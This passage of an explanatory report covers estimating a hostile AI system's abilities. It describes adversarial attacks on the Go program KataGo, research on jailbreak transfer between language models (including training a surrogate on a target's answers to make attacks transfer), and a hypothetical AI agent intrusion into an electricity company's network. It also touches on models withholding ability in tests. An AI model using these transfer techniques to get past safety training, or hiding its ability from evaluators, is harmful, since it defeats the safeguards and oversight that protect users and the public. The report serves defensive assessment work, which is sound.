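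Go programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of each game, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. The first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this version lost all 1,000 games.

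They then trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search (looking ahead at possible moves) helped, but not enough:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
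|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but an examiner who saw only its games against KataGo would rate it far above the best program in the world. Its 97.3% win rate in those games corresponds to a lead of about 620 points on the rating scale used in chess. No single scale of ability can represent these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The scales that CAISI and Epoch AI use for language models would also miss this kind of weakness, because they summarise performance on a fixed set of tasks rather than on tasks an opponent has chosen to exploit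 it.

KataGo's training may explain the blind spot. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets a strategy it wouldn't use, so it can be excellent on average and still misjudge positions that a hostile opponent can create. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go should also be a favourable case for robustness, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the training consists of contests. A language model has a much wider range of possible inputs and is usually less skilled relative to people.

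### When an attack fails but the weakness is there

Wang and colleagues also tested the unchanged adversary against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A defender who saw only these results might conclude that the other programs mostly lacked KataGo's weakness.

Several Go programs shared KataGo's weakness, but the original attack was fitted to KataGo and kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. A person could adapt the idea to a different opponent. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring strategy without a computer's help. This researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server and also beat Leela Zero when it was searching 100,000 steps per move. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt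 and Sai in the same way.

Attempts to fix the weakness ran into the same problem. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, first against the attack already known and then against adversaries trained to beat the defended program:

| Defence | Known attack | After further training of the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions containing rings | Never won | Won up to 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Won a few percent | Won up to 90% |
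| A different type of network | Won 2.5% | Won 78% |

KataGo's developer had already adopted the first defence. Overcoming it took only 8% of the computing the defence had used. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at a moderate level of search.

The second defence gave partial protection. One new adversary won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 steps per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The adversary from the last round, trained with 26% as much computation as the defended program, won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps.

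For the third defence, the researchers tested whether KataGo's type of network had caused the blind spot. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The original adversary rarely beat the new program, but a version trained further against it won most games, so the network type wasn't the cause.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn a defense against each one almost separately. A defender who learns that an opponent has fixed a known weakness should therefore try variations of the attack before assuming the weakness is gone.

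### From altered images to language models

Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on the answers of a classifier they could reach only over the internet. Most of the altered images that fooled the substitute also fooled the original. Two years later, Ambra Demontis and colleagues found that transfer depends on factors including the models' complexity and the similarity of their gradients, according to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025).

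A gradient shows which small changes to an image would increase a model's error most. If two classifiers have similar gradients, a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. But calculating a gradient exactly requires the model's weights, so a defender with black-box access can't check this similarity directly.

Transfer between language models is less consistent. Some jailbreaks work on many models, while others work only on the model they were designed for. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) is the most direct attempt to predict which jailbreaks will transfer.

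### Measuring strength and similarity

Angell and colleagues studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and collected ten answers to each from every model. Another AI model then scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). If $J_1, \dots, J_{10}$ are the scores for one attack on one model, then

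$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j J_j$$

Strength is an attack's average score over ten tries, so it measures how dependably the attack works. Success is the score of the worst answer, which is the highest of the ten. An attack that gets one answer scoring 0.9 and nine scoring 0 has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. An attack counted as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5.

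To measure how similar two models are inside, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal state about four fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others that produced the closest internal states. Two models are similar if their lists overlap. With $G$ and $G'$ as the two models' full sets of such pairs, the similarity is

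$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If the two lists for an instruction share $s$ entries on average, their similarity is $s/(200-s)$. A similarity of 0.28 means the models agree on about 44 of the 100 neighbours, and 0.42 means about 59. The measure can compare models with different numbers of parameters. Because the instructions are harmless, it also captures more than whether the models refuse the same things.

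Angell and colleagues then measured how well an attack's strength on one model (the surrogate) predicts whether it works on another (the target). They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that works on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen attack that fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, an attack's strength tended to predict transfer better when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC. Among dissimilar pairs, AUROC varied widely and was sometimes high. High similarity is therefore a good reason to expect strong attacks to transfer, though they may also transfer between dissimilar models. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

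The AUROC measures only how well the surrogate ranks attacks. It could be high even if the target resisted almost all of them, as long as the few that worked were the strongest on the surrogate. To estimate the probability that a particular attack will transfer, a defender must also know how vulnerable the target is overall.

### Making the surrogate more similar

Angell and colleagues next tested whether training a surrogate on the target's answers would make attacks transfer better. They used three pairs of models from different families and trained each surrogate on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To stop the surrogate from losing its safety training, they added 5,120 of its own refusals. They never sent the target a harmful request during this training.

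When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, the similarity between them rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs of untrained models in the study had a similarity above 0.5. Most of the increase came early in training. The same training had almost no effect on two models from the same family, probably because such models often already share data or descend from the same original.

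Attacks that were strong on the surrogate then worked better on the target in all three pairs. This held for both the established jailbreaks and new attacks designed on the trained surrogate. It also held for every threshold the researchers used to define a strong attack, from 0.5 to 0.9.

This experiment is better evidence of causation than the comparison across 380 pairs, because the researchers changed the surrogate and transfer improved. But training changes more than similarity at one layer, and transfer didn't rise in step with the similarity measure. The experiment also covered only three pairs, one training recipe and one kind of new attack. All the targets were open-weight models without external filters, so the gain against a commercial service could be smaller.

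### What happens inside the target

Ball and colleagues looked for causes inside the models. They studied strings of apparently meaningless text, found by automated search, that can stop a model from refusing when added to a harmful question. They generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful questions on four small or older models, then tested each string on the other questions.

Earlier research had found that a model's internal state moves in a particular direction when it is about to refuse. To find this direction, $v$, researchers subtract the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on harmful ones. If $a$ is the state on a question alone and $a'$ the state with the string added, the "push" away from refusal is

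$$\text{push} = a\cdot v - a'\cdot v$$

In all four models, strings with a larger push were more likely to work on other questions. Similarity in meaning between two questions explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A statistical model that combined the push with two other internal measurements explained 69% of this variation for Qwen-2.5, 59% for Llama 2 and 50% for Vicuna, but only 19% for Llama 3.2.

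These percentages are for strings moved between questions within the same model. The prediction was weaker between models. The same measurements explained 35% of the variation when strings were moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen-2.5, and 4% in the opposite direction, where almost no strings worked.

The two studies are consistent. If two models represent text in similar ways, a string that pushes one away from refusing will probably push the other too. But Angell and colleagues' measure of similarity is the same in both directions, while transfer between Qwen and Llama 3.2 was much stronger in one direction than the other. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, which hides such differences.

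### From sturdy models to weak ones

Other evidence shows the same imbalance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that hijacking attacks developed on robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) took jailbreaks found on open models and tried them on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those from Llama-3.1-8B transferred best on average, ahead of those from Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which were much easier to break.

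Part of the explanation is that a weak model is vulnerable to many attacks, wherever they come from. The choice of surrogate still matters. A weakness found on a robust surrogate is more likely to exist in the target, but a robust surrogate won't reveal faults that only a weaker target has. An easily broken surrogate will produce many more candidate weaknesses, but most of them may not exist in the target.

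Some weaknesses are common to many models. In the hijacking competition, Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. They also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models. This set can't be used to estimate a transfer rate, because they included only attacks that had failed to transfer. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may make transfer look more common.

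### From large models to small ones

A defender's surrogate will often be much smaller than the target. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) created 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, and tested whether the prompts transferred to six models with between 125 million and 1 billion parameters.

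The transfer rate varied with the small model and the type of attack, and asking for more answers to each prompt made little difference. Even a low rate was informative, because the small models almost never gave a harmful answer to a harmless prompt, while a jailbreak often produced at least one or two harmful answers in 20. Cai and colleagues used this difference to build a filter that tries each prompt on a small model before the large one sees it. The filter reduced missed attacks by 32% on average compared with one that read only the prompt, but by 57% for one type of attack and under 8% for another.

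This evidence has two limitations for someone looking for weak points. The attacks transferred from large models to small ones, but a defender with a small surrogate needs the reverse. Cai and colleagues also compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts, not with plain harmful requests. A tiny model with little safety training may produce harmful text whenever the subject is harmful, so some of the apparent transfer may be the small model's failure to refuse.

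### Predicting transfer without the target's internals

The best predictors of transfer in these studies require information that a black-box defender doesn't have. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure uses the target's internal states on thousands of prompts, and Ball and colleagues' push measure uses its internal state on every attack. A defender with the target's weights can calculate both, but can then attack the target directly instead of predicting transfer.

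A defender without the target's weights has to rely on indirect signs that another model is similar to it inside. One sign is that both belong to the same model family, which fingerprinting may reveal. Another possible sign is that a trained copy repeats many of the target's mistakes on new prompts. However, the experiments by Angell and colleagues don't show how well agreement between answers predicts whether attacks will transfer, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

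The defender can also estimate how likely a weakness found on its surrogate is to transfer to the target by trying it on several open models from other families and counting how many share it. A weakness that appears in eight of ten models is more likely to transfer than one that appears in two. The estimate will be too high if the target is more robust than the open models, which is likely for a leading commercial system.

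Surrogates are therefore most useful for deciding what to test first. Suppose an attack chosen without a surrogate works on the target 0.5% of the time, and one that was strong on the surrogate works 5% of the time. The defender would need an average of 20 attempts for a success instead of 200. If the target's operator limits queries or closes suspicious accounts, this difference could decide whether a direct test is possible.

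### Interpreting success and failure

As in tests of ability, a genuine success shows that the target has the weakness, at least in the version and set-up tested, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Angell and colleagues warn that weak judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it contains nothing harmful, and so greatly overstate how well jailbreaks transfer.

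An attack may fail by chance. Angell and colleagues found that for nearly one attack in five, the scores of ten answers from the same model ranged all the way from 0 to 1. A single try of such an attack could easily suggest that the model was safe.

It can take many failed attacks to establish that a target probably lacks a weakness. In the Go experiments, ELF OpenGo had the ring weakness, but the unchanged adversary beat it in only 3.5% of games. Someone who watched ten games would have had a 70% chance of seeing no adversary wins ($0.965^{10} \approx 0.70$). Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a target shares a weakness with the surrogate, and that an attack from the surrogate would work 6% of the time if it does. One failure lowers the defender's estimate only to 48%, while fifty independent failures would lower it to about 4%.

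That calculation assumes that the defender knows the 6% figure. If the attack is so closely fitted to the surrogate that it would never work on the target, the defender learns nothing about the underlying weakness from even a thousand failures. A failure is more informative if the defender has adapted the attack to the target, as the researchers did with the new Go program, and it still fails after serious effort.

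### Updates and outer filters

A new version of a model can have different weaknesses from the old one. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest KataGo also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An early attack on that much earlier version did poorly against the later two. KataGo's developer later started 0.08% of training games from ring positions. The adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version that did only a little search. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 search steps.

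A company can update a model behind an API without telling its customers, so a defender should record the version and date of every result and repeat the important tests. Gao and colleagues' method of comparing answers can help detect a change, but it won't show whether the weakness is gone.

Outer filters, which check what goes into or comes out of a model, can block an attack even if the model itself is vulnerable. In its hijacking tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left these filters on for the American models, as they would be for the public, but ran the open-weight models without any, as a company hosting its own copy might. This comparison is useful to a company choosing between the two, but it doesn't show how much of the American models' advantage comes from the models themselves. CAISI also warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own APIs could give different results, especially for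 security.

An opponent who runs its own system can add or remove filters or change the harness at any time, so the best test is one that resembles the encounter the defender expects. The agents that attacked Pasquini and colleagues' decoys, for instance, ignored hidden instructions, so a defender who plans to stop an intruder by hijacking it would need to measure that weakness on agents attacking a system like the defender's own.

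## Combining the evidence into one estimate

A defender has to combine fingerprints, attack logs and test scores into a single judgement that others can act on. The hypothetical case below shows how this might work. Its details and figures are invented except where the text names a source.

An electricity company discovers that an AI agent has been on its office network. The agent got in through an unpatched server, collected some passwords and reached two more machines, work that would take a skilled person about three hours. It didn't reach the separate network that controls the substations. The security team thinks reaching that network would take a skilled person 40 hours, and wants to know whether the system behind the agent could do it.

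### Which model was it?

The agent left some text on a decoy server, and a classifier attributes it to model X. The classifier covers 15 known models and is right 90% of the time, about the same accuracy as in the best trap experiments. Before seeing this result, the team gave X a 10% chance of being the author.

If the attacker used X, the classifier had a 90% chance of naming it. If the attacker used one of the other 14 models, the classifier had a 10% chance of being wrong. With evenly spread errors, X gets one fourteenth of them, or about 0.7%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is X is

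$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times \frac{0.10}{14}} = \frac{0.0900}{0.0964} \approx 93\%$$

This assumes that the attacker used a model on the list. The team now allows a 30% chance that the attacker didn't, which reduces each listed model's chance to 70% of its earlier value. The classifier can't name an unlisted model correctly, and the team assumes it would pick each of the 15 names equally often.

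| True model | Chance beforehand | Chance that the classifier names X | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7% | 90% | 0.0630 | 72% |
| One of the other 14 | 63% | 0.7% | 0.0045 | 5% |
| Unlisted | 30% | 6.7% | 0.0200 | 23% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.0875. Most of the remaining doubt now comes from unlisted models.

The even assignment is probably the weakest assumption here. A model fine-tuned from X would often look like X. If the classifier labeled a third of unlisted models as X, the chance that the attacker used X would be only 38%. This would matter less if most of those models were closely related to X and had similar abilities.

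### What could it do?

Outside testers have found that X completes half of the hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They used one harness and a modest token budget, so an attacker might get more out of the model. The team multiplies the eight hours by an uncertain factor:

| Multiplier | Length of task completed half the time | Team's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 25% |
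| 2 | 16 hours | 40% |
| 4 | 32 hours | 25% |
| 7 | 56 hours | 10% |

The highest multiplier is close to the one AISI found on hacking tasks when it raised the token budget twentyfold. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* handles the same problem with two forecasts, a conservative one for unoptimised agents and a higher one for agents with better tools, prompts and harnesses.

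The team then combines the possible models and gives X a 95% chance of managing eight-hour tasks, which leaves room for error in the published test, and a 10% chance of managing 40-hour tasks.

| If the attacker used | Probability | Chance it manages 8-hour tasks | Chance it manages 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72% | 95% | 10% |
| Another listed model | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| An unlisted model | 23% | 80% | 50% |
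| All cases, weighted | | 89% | 19% |

Unlisted models account for 11 of the 19 percentage points in the last column. If the team had treated the list as complete, it would have been more confident about which model it faced (93%) but would have put the chance of a 40-hour attack at only 10% instead of 19%.

The estimate should be a floor with a wide range above it, because the evidence constrains the system's minimum ability much better than its maximum. The log shows that the system did three hours' work at least once, whichever model it was. The eight-hour floor holds only if the model is X, and nothing in the evidence sets a ceiling. High test scores don't set a ceiling either. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so honest scores can't get much above 93%. A model at that level could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires.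 Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on its capability index, with an interval that extends 4.4 points above the score but only 2.5 below it.

The team leaves withheld ability out of the total because it has no measured rate of sandbagging, and readers would struggle to spot a guess inside the 19%. It reports separately that the testers trained X on one correct solution to a hacking task, that the scores hardly rose, and that this wouldn't rule out an ability that only a secret signature unlocks.

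### Counting each source once

The agent also called itself X when it logged in, but the classifier had already used that name. An analyst who treated the name as a separate clue, ten times as likely if the model is X as if it is not, would raise the probability from 72% to 96% by counting the same evidence twice.

Shared data can be harder to notice. A score on one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* isn't independent support for the index. Anthropic's internal index isn't fully independent of Epoch's either. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and took most of the roughly 300 models in its index from Epoch's public data, though most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own.

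If $n$ estimates each have a standard error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging four independent estimates, each with an error of 10 points, reduces the error to 5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has an error of 9.2 points, so the other three estimates add very little. Shared assumptions can correlate errors as easily as shared data can. For example, two laboratories that both stop their tests at 10 million tokens may produce estimates that agree closely but are both too low.

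### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies have worked on this kind of judgement for decades. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how the director of America's Defense Intelligence Agency asked in the 1970s why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, sets out the current rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), which assigns probability ranges to words, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 80% to 95% for "very likely".

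The rules separate likelihood, which is how probable the event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. A team could reach 19% from hundreds of well-documented cases or from a few guesses. The standard doesn't define its levels of confidence, and agencies have used them inconsistently. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* criticises an American estimate of Iran's nuclear programme for attaching a level of confidence to a flat statement that Iranian military bodies had been working on weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the analysts were certain of this or thought it probable.

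One practical way to judge confidence is to see how far the answer moves when the assumptions change. The electricity company's team varies the chance of an unlisted model, before the classifier's result, from 10% to 50%, and the chance that such a model could manage the 40-hour attack from 20% to 80%. The total ranges from 10% to 38%. The eight-hour figure is steadier, because most of it comes from X's published tests. The team's judgement reads:

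The system behind the intrusion can very likely (89%) complete attacks that take a skilled person eight hours. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because it rests mainly on one outside test of model X. We put the chance that the system can complete the 40-hour attack on the control network at 19%. Our confidence in that figure is low because reasonable assumptions give anything from 10% to 38%, and more than half of the 19% comes from models that nobody outside has tested. Both estimates assume that X wasn't withholding ability in its tests, and one round of further training gave no sign that it was.

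In the standard's terms, 19% is "very unlikely", a phrase that could easily reassure a manager who should be worried. The number is safer.

### Systems the defender has never observed

The team's 50% for unlisted models has to cover both an obscure model that someone has fine-tuned at home and the unreleased work of a leading laboratory. Hugging Face met a system of the second kind in July. Outsiders rarely learn how far such systems are ahead, but the chart that accompanied Kaplan's disclosure on training compute included three models that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, gives their scores on Anthropic's internal index:

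| Month in 2026 | Public model | Unreleased model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, so Anthropic's public models had gained about 1.9 points a month since then. At that rate, November's lead equals about three and a half months of progress. The September model was still ahead of every public Claude model in early December, which also suggests a lead of at least two months. These scores measure general ability, and the gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller.

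OpenAI also has an unreleased model, but the public figure for it is a pretraining loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Loss is hard to convert into an estimate of capability. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, with no similar acceleration on the capability index.

A hostile developer has little reason to publish such a chart. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

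For a developer that publishes nothing, a defender can start with the hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that, can perform

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3 \times 10^{25}$$

operations in 90 days. About 32,000 such chips would reach 10²⁶, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Hardware therefore limits the size of a training run, and how many agents the developer can run at once, but is a poor guide to how capable one agent is. An outsider who counts the chips also can't see how many of them are training models and how many are serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing, and how much of its research AI performs, because the public can't observe either.

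Staffing can reveal what a developer is working on. A laboratory that hires a team of exploit writers is probably planning more than a chatbot. But the number of researchers is a weaker guide to the pace of work than it used to be, since AI now does part of the work. METR studied this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, using staff interviews and scores for unreleased models. Globaia reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Even with this access, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

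Release history gives a rough forecast. Each of the last two Fable releases added nearly 5 points, so the next would score about 184 if the trend held. Anthropic already had a model at 186 in November, so a defender relying on that forecast would have slightly underestimated what existed. Release dates also reflect decisions that have little to do with a model's ability. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

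### How fast an estimate ages

Britain's AI Security Institute calls its hardest simulated company network Zero Energy. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence.

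Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol in its own hacking tests in July and unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. An estimate based on Sol's best results would have been badly out of date within about two months. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute itself had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer".

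The jump from never to always probably exaggerates the change in skill. If an attack needs 20 steps in a row, and the agent completes each with probability $s$, it completes the whole attack with probability $s^{20}$. That is about 1% when $s$ is 80%, and 82% when $s$ is 99%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on other hacking tests and finds large but less dramatic gains:

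| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Irregular's results are separate evidence. The many news reports on Zero Energy are not, because they all describe the same runs.

An estimate can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its earlier simulated network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also broke into a simulated industrial control system that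 no earlier model had beaten, so the improvement was probably real.

The electricity company's team should therefore put an expiry date on its judgement. Progress on Anthropic's index is about two points a month, so a figure that was accurate to within two points can be off by about four a month later. The team should also redo the work whenever a much stronger model appears, since the attacker may switch to it.

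### The costs of being wrong

The company could isolate its control network better for $500,000. It expects a successful attack on the substations to cost $10 million, and assumes that a system able to manage 40-hour attacks would succeed in half of its attempts. With a 19% chance that the attacker has such a system, the expected loss from one attempt is

$$0.19 \times 0.5 \times \$10\text{ million} \approx \$950{,}000$$

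The work pays for itself if that chance is above 10%. The team's whole range, 10% to 38%, is at or above the line, so the company can go ahead without a better estimate. (The sum assumes that isolation would stop the attack completely, but it also ignores second attempts.)

If the team had guessed too low, the company might not have found out until the power failed. Defences also take time to build. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within months, so a defender whose estimate is three months behind has lost much of that time.

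Guessing too high wastes money and can lead to worse decisions elsewhere. A government that overrates a rival may rush its own systems past their safety tests, or restrict products that pose little danger. Zero Energy could easily lead to such an overestimate. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that, besides having their safeguards off, the models faced no security team and got a head start from a setup error, so a real company could be harder to break into. Overestimates are also harder to correct, because when no attack comes, nobody knows whether the estimate was too high or the defences deterred the attacker.

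A sound estimate should state:

- which model and version it covers, and the chance that the attacker is using a different one
- the task, and how often the system would have to succeed at it
- the harness, token budget and safeguards in the tests
- the ability that the evidence already establishes, and a range above it with a stated probability
- what anyone did to look for withheld ability
- which pieces of evidence share data or assumptions
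- how much confidence the evidence deserves, and which assumption would change the answer most
- the date of the evidence, and when to repeat the work
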